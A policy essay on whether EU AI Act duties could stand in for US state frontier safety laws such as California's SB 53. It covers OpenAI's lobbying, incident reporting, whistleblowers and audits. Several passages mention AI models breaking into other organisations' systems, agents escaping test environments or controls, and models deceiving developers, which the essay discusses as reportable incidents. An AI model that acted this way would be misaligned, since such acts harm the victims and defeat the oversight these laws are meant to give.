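The claim that the EU would be the only binding regulator needs to be limited to rules written for frontier safety, and even then it is slightly false because South Korea also has such rules. If state laws were preempted without replacement, the EU would have the only binding frontier safety rules with penalties large enough to worry a major developer. This refers to the penalties the law allows, not to any imposed so far.

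This narrower conclusion should worry Kendal less than his own version. The US government could still block Americans' access to a model, at least until a court ruled otherwise, and it has already used that power, while the EU has not yet restricted any model. But EU law would have detailed, binding rules on which dangers developers must test for before a launch and what they must report afterwards, and US law would have no binding rules on either.

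## Whether the EU rules make state laws unnecessary

If American developers will owe safety duties to the EU whatever Congress does, a company can reasonably ask why it should also owe similar duties to California, New York and Illinois. OpenAI raised this question with California in August 2025, before any governor had signed a state frontier law, and argued that the state should accept the European rules. Kendal instead sees the reach of EU law as a reason for Congress to write American rules.

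### OpenAI's request to California

On 11 August 2025, while California's legislature was debating SB 53, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, Chris Lehane, sent Governor Gavin Newsom a letter titled *Recognition of International and Federal AI Safety Frameworks for State Law Compliance*. Lehane (2025) asked the state to consider a developer compliant if it signed "a parallel regulatory framework like the CoP", meaning the EU's Code of Practice, or made a safety agreement with a federal agency. He argued that the Code already contained requirements similar to many that California was considering, and that a state could not carry out reviews that need national security expertise. OpenAI (2025) added in a summary the next day that a patchwork of state rules would help Chinese competitors, who were unlikely to obey them.

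Under this proposal, if Bayline had signed the Code and then ignored its own safety framework, California would still have had to treat it as compliant, and only the Commission could have acted. The Commission had no enforcement powers for the first seven months of 2026, so during that time neither could have penalised Bayline. The federal alternative required even less of companies, since they can end their agreements with CAISI at will. The letter also did not explain whether a company would lose its exemption if it broke the Code or withdrew from it.

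Goldman (2025), in *A 3-person policy nonprofit that worked on California’s AI safety law*, reports that Nathan Calvin, the general counsel of Encode, argued that the provision could have exempted OpenAI and other major developers from key duties. Calvin waited until Newsom had signed SB 53 to say so publicly because he did not want the bill to become a story about Encode fighting OpenAI. By then, OpenAI had subpoenaed Calvin and Encode in its lawsuit with Elon Musk. Calvin called this intimidation, while OpenAI said it wanted to know who was working with Encode.

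The newsletter writer nomadsvagabonds objected that Lehane had confused harmonisation with substitution, and that his letter used the language of the first to ask for the second. Regulators harmonise their rules when they align definitions and cut duplicate paperwork but keep their own powers to enforce. With substitution, compliance with one regime counts as compliance with the other, and the second regulator loses its say. The writer conceded that California should not test models against classified biological threats, but argued that a state can require published safety protocols and incident reports.

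California did not adopt the request. Newsom's *SB 53 Signing Message* describes a "compliance pathway" only for incident reporting, and says the state would need to act again if national standards came to "maintain or exceed" the law's protections. But the legislature had weakened the bill in other ways. A California Assembly committee analysis lists late amendments that limited some reportable incidents to those causing actual harm and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million. Fortune (2025) reports that OpenAI, which had not endorsed the bill, told news outlets it was pleased with the result.

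### The reversal of August 2026

A year later, OpenAI asked California for more regulation. On 21 August 2026, a month after the company disclosed the Hugging Face break-in, its global affairs team called for amendments to SB 53 in a LinkedIn post quoted in Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*. The team asked the state to require monitoring of models "under training or evaluation" for conduct that could breach another organisation's security. It also wanted stronger cybersecurity throughout a model's development.

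The Code of Practice would be a poor substitute for such a rule, because lawyers dispute whether the AI Act applies to a model still in testing. OpenAI also said in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* (Lehane, 2026) that companies should promptly notify any organisation whose systems their models break into. Article 55 of the AI Act requires a report to the AI Office but no notice to the victim.

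OpenAI had reasons besides safety to change its position. In *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*, Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) notes that OpenAI had lobbied against SB 53 and now needed to reassure regulators and investors. Darren Kimura, who runs the AI control company AI Squared, told him that costly monitoring rules could act as a "moat" against smaller competitors, though Kimura accepted that the rules might be necessary. In 2025, OpenAI had itself cited the burden on small firms as an argument against state rules.

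OpenAI still wants a single national standard. In July 2026, Lehane (2026) warned states against "policy creep" in *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action*. He calls his plan to reach that standard through matching state laws "reverse federalism". By September he was urging states to "fill the vacuum" until Congress acted, and he endorsed four more California bills, including some that OpenAI had previously declined to support. Neither post repeats the idea that signing the EU Code should excuse a company from state law.

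California is moving beyond the Code in some respects. On 18 September Newsom ordered state agencies to recommend changes to the law within two months. According to CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026), he asked for proposals on outside evaluators, independent checks of safety frameworks, a "kill switch" and wider incident reporting. He had vetoed a bill with some of the same measures in 2024. On 18 November his office announced next steps on mandatory standards and oversight (Governor of California, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, 2026).

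### The duties side by side

OpenAI was right that the regimes overlap. CSIS attributes much of the similarity to the same people and companies working on both. Yoshua Bengio, for example, supported California's vetoed 2024 bill and then led the group that wrote the Code's provisions on technical risk mitigation. The important differences for Americans are who can see the results of the safety work and who can act on them.

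| Duty | State frontier laws | EU AI Act and Code | Would the EU rules replace it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publication | The framework, with redactions, and a report on each new model | A summary of training content; under the Code, summaries of the framework and model reports where publication helps to assess or reduce risk | Only in part |
| Incidents to report | In California, mostly those that have already caused death, injury or catastrophic damage | Deaths and other serious harm; in the Commission's view, also serious cybersecurity breaches | Mostly, and the EU list is wider |
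| Who receives the reports | State authorities, such as California's Office of Emergency Services | The AI Office | No |
| Whistleblowers | Protection in California and Illinois, none in New York's law | Protection for people who report breaches of EU law | Not reliably for staff in America |
| Audits | Independent audits in Illinois from 2028; elsewhere, disclosure of any outside assessment | Outside evaluators under the Code, with exceptions | Only in part |
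| Leaving the regime | No right to opt out | A company can leave the Code at any time, and the Act by keeping its models out of Europe | No |

Publication lets outsiders check a company's promises. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, claimed that OpenAI had broken its own safety framework when it launched GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model that the company considered a high cybersecurity risk. Fortune (2026) reported that SB 53 had made the framework's commitments legally binding. Whether or not the claim was correct, the group could make it because it could compare the published framework with the launch, which it could not have done if OpenAI had sent the framework only to the AI Office.

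California's law is weaker than the EU rules on incident reporting. LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* explains that SB 53 requires a company to report stolen model weights or a loss of control only if someone dies or is physically injured. If intruders copied Bayline's weights and hurt nobody, Bayline would have five days to tell the AI Office under the Code, but it would not have to tell California. Americans would therefore lose little in a case like this if California's reporting duty were removed.

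The EU's duty to report serious incidents also has a gap, which LawAI traces to how the AI Act defines a "serious incident". The definition was written with finished products in mind, and it covers deaths, disruption of critical infrastructure and serious harm to property, among other things. Nobody was hurt in the Hugging Face break-in, and "property" appears to mean physical objects, so the Act, read literally, might not have required OpenAI to report it. The Commission's guidelines add cybersecurity breaches, but they do not bind the courts. OpenAI reported the break-in anyway, but it has not said whether it reported a June breach of an Australian government health portal.

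California could soon have the clearer reporting rule. LawAI recommends that the state require companies to report any theft of unreleased weights, escape from controls or autonomous cyberattack, even if no harm results. When a model deceives its developer, SB 53 now requires the company to judge whether "catastrophic risk" has increased. A company can more easily tell whether an agent has left its test environment.

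It also matters to Americans which agency receives a report. California's Office of Emergency Services may pass reports to the governor, the legislature and the federal government, but the EU's AI Office is not required to share its reports with American officials.

If SB 53 disappeared, an engineer in San Francisco would lose whistleblower protection that EU law might not replace. Suppose she warns the authorities that Bayline's next model could help someone make a pathogen, and Bayline fires her. SB 53 protects her even if Bayline has broken no law. The EU's whistleblowing directive covers reports of breaches of EU law, and it works through the national laws of member states, so she would have to bring a claim under one of those laws against an American employer. She might succeed if Bayline also employed her through a European office, but most of its safety staff could not count on that.

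The Code's outside evaluators try to make a model do something dangerous, while Illinois's auditors check whether the company has done what it promised. Bayline could pass the evaluation and fail the audit if its model was safe but its managers had skipped half the steps in its framework. The Code also lets a company do without outside evaluators if its model is similar to one already considered safe, or if the company cannot find qualified people.

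### Strong duties or weak ones

A supporter of a bare moratorium could reassure the public in two ways. One is to argue that EU law already makes companies do the important safety work, as OpenAI's 2025 letter assumed. The stronger this argument is, the more grounds Kendal has for complaint. For example, California and the EU both still have to settle which escapes by AI agents count as reportable incidents. If a moratorium made SB 53 unenforceable, only the EU's answer would be legally binding, and American legislators could lobby the AI Office but not overrule it.

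One could instead argue that EU duties are too weak to give Brussels much power. This largely answers the sovereignty complaint, because a regulator that has fined nobody and cannot control what a company sells in Ohio is hardly governing Americans. But it makes the complaint about protection worse, because Americans would lose the state duties and have to rely on that weak regulator. For example, the AI Office cannot delay an American launch by withholding approval, which should reassure Kendal, but that also means it cannot stop a dangerous model from reaching Americans.

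A defender of the moratorium can avoid this dilemma by arguing that the state laws also achieve almost nothing. SB 53 lets companies set their own limits, and its $1 million penalty is 0.0025% of a $40 billion annual turnover. Americans would then lose little if Congress blocked the state laws, however weak the EU rules are.

This position is coherent, but it depends on showing that laws with so little effect are burdensome enough to justify blocking them. The burden of duplication looks small for the largest companies, since OpenAI already uses one framework for both California and the EU. The argument also covers only the state laws as they stand. A ten-year moratorium would have blocked any version of SB 53 that California adopted by 2035, and the state began work on a stronger version after the incidents of 2026, within a year of passing the first.

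The dilemma is also less clear-cut because EU duties vary in strength. They are fairly strong on testing, where a company would probably do the work once for both markets, but they offer little on public disclosure or on protecting American staff. A bare moratorium could therefore increase European influence over how companies test models while leaving Americans with less information about the results. Kendal and Haykel could then both have valid complaints about different duties.

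### What each side would do about it

Keeping the state laws is the simplest remedy and depends on the fewest premises. It requires only that the states have useful rules (premise 1) and that the proposal would remove them without replacement (premise 2). It makes sense whether the EU is strong or weak. Newsom goes further and says California's policy "should be the national baseline", according to TheWrap's *California Gov. Gavin Newsom Signs Executive Order to Rein in AI*. But state laws don't reduce European influence, and they leave voters in the other 47 states dependent on rules written in three, which is a milder form of Kendal's complaint.

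A federal floor, as in Trahan's revised bill, answers both complaints, because Congress would write the rule and states could still exceed it. The case for a floor rests on premise 1, since a national minimum is needed only because no federal law now sets one. That case does not require EU rules to affect American models. The floor also passes nomadsvagabonds's proposed test for preemption, that the federal standard must meet or exceed what the states provide.

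Industry groups prefer a federal ceiling, which would answer the sovereignty complaint at least as well if it came with real duties. The fear that Brussels would otherwise set the terms for American models makes a single national rule more urgent, but only if premises 3 and 4 hold. The ceiling would provide adequate protection only if its duties matched the state ones and the Commerce Department enforced them, in which case premise 2 is false. It would also stop states from adding duties later, such as the near-miss reports that LawAI wants California to require.

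Under mutual recognition, each regulator would accept some of the compliance work a company does for the other. OpenAI's 2025 request was a one-sided version, in which California would have given up enforcement and received nothing from the EU. A better version would let Bayline send the same incident report to California and the EU, while both kept the power to investigate and fine it. SB 53 leaves some room for this because it requires the state's technology department to recommend updates each year that take account of international standards (Governor of California, 2025).

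This remedy depends on premises 3 and 4 more than the other remedies do. California could safely accept European compliance only if the EU enforced its duties and the company applied the same safeguards to the models it sold in California. If Bayline used a filter in Lyon and switched it off in Los Angeles, its European paperwork would be accurate, but California could learn nothing from it about the risk to Californians. Recognition is therefore safest for test results, which describe the model itself, and least safe for filters and monitoring.

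The last option is to press the EU to retreat. President Trump's tariff threats in 2025 were aimed at European digital rules in general, but the same pressure could be used against the AI Act. Someone who wants this must believe premises 3 and 4, because there would be no reason to use trade leverage against rules with no effect in America. A European retreat would satisfy the sovereignty complaint without an act of Congress. But if a moratorium had already removed the state duties, it would leave Americans with lawsuits after the fact, the discretion of federal officials, and a Korean law with very small fines.
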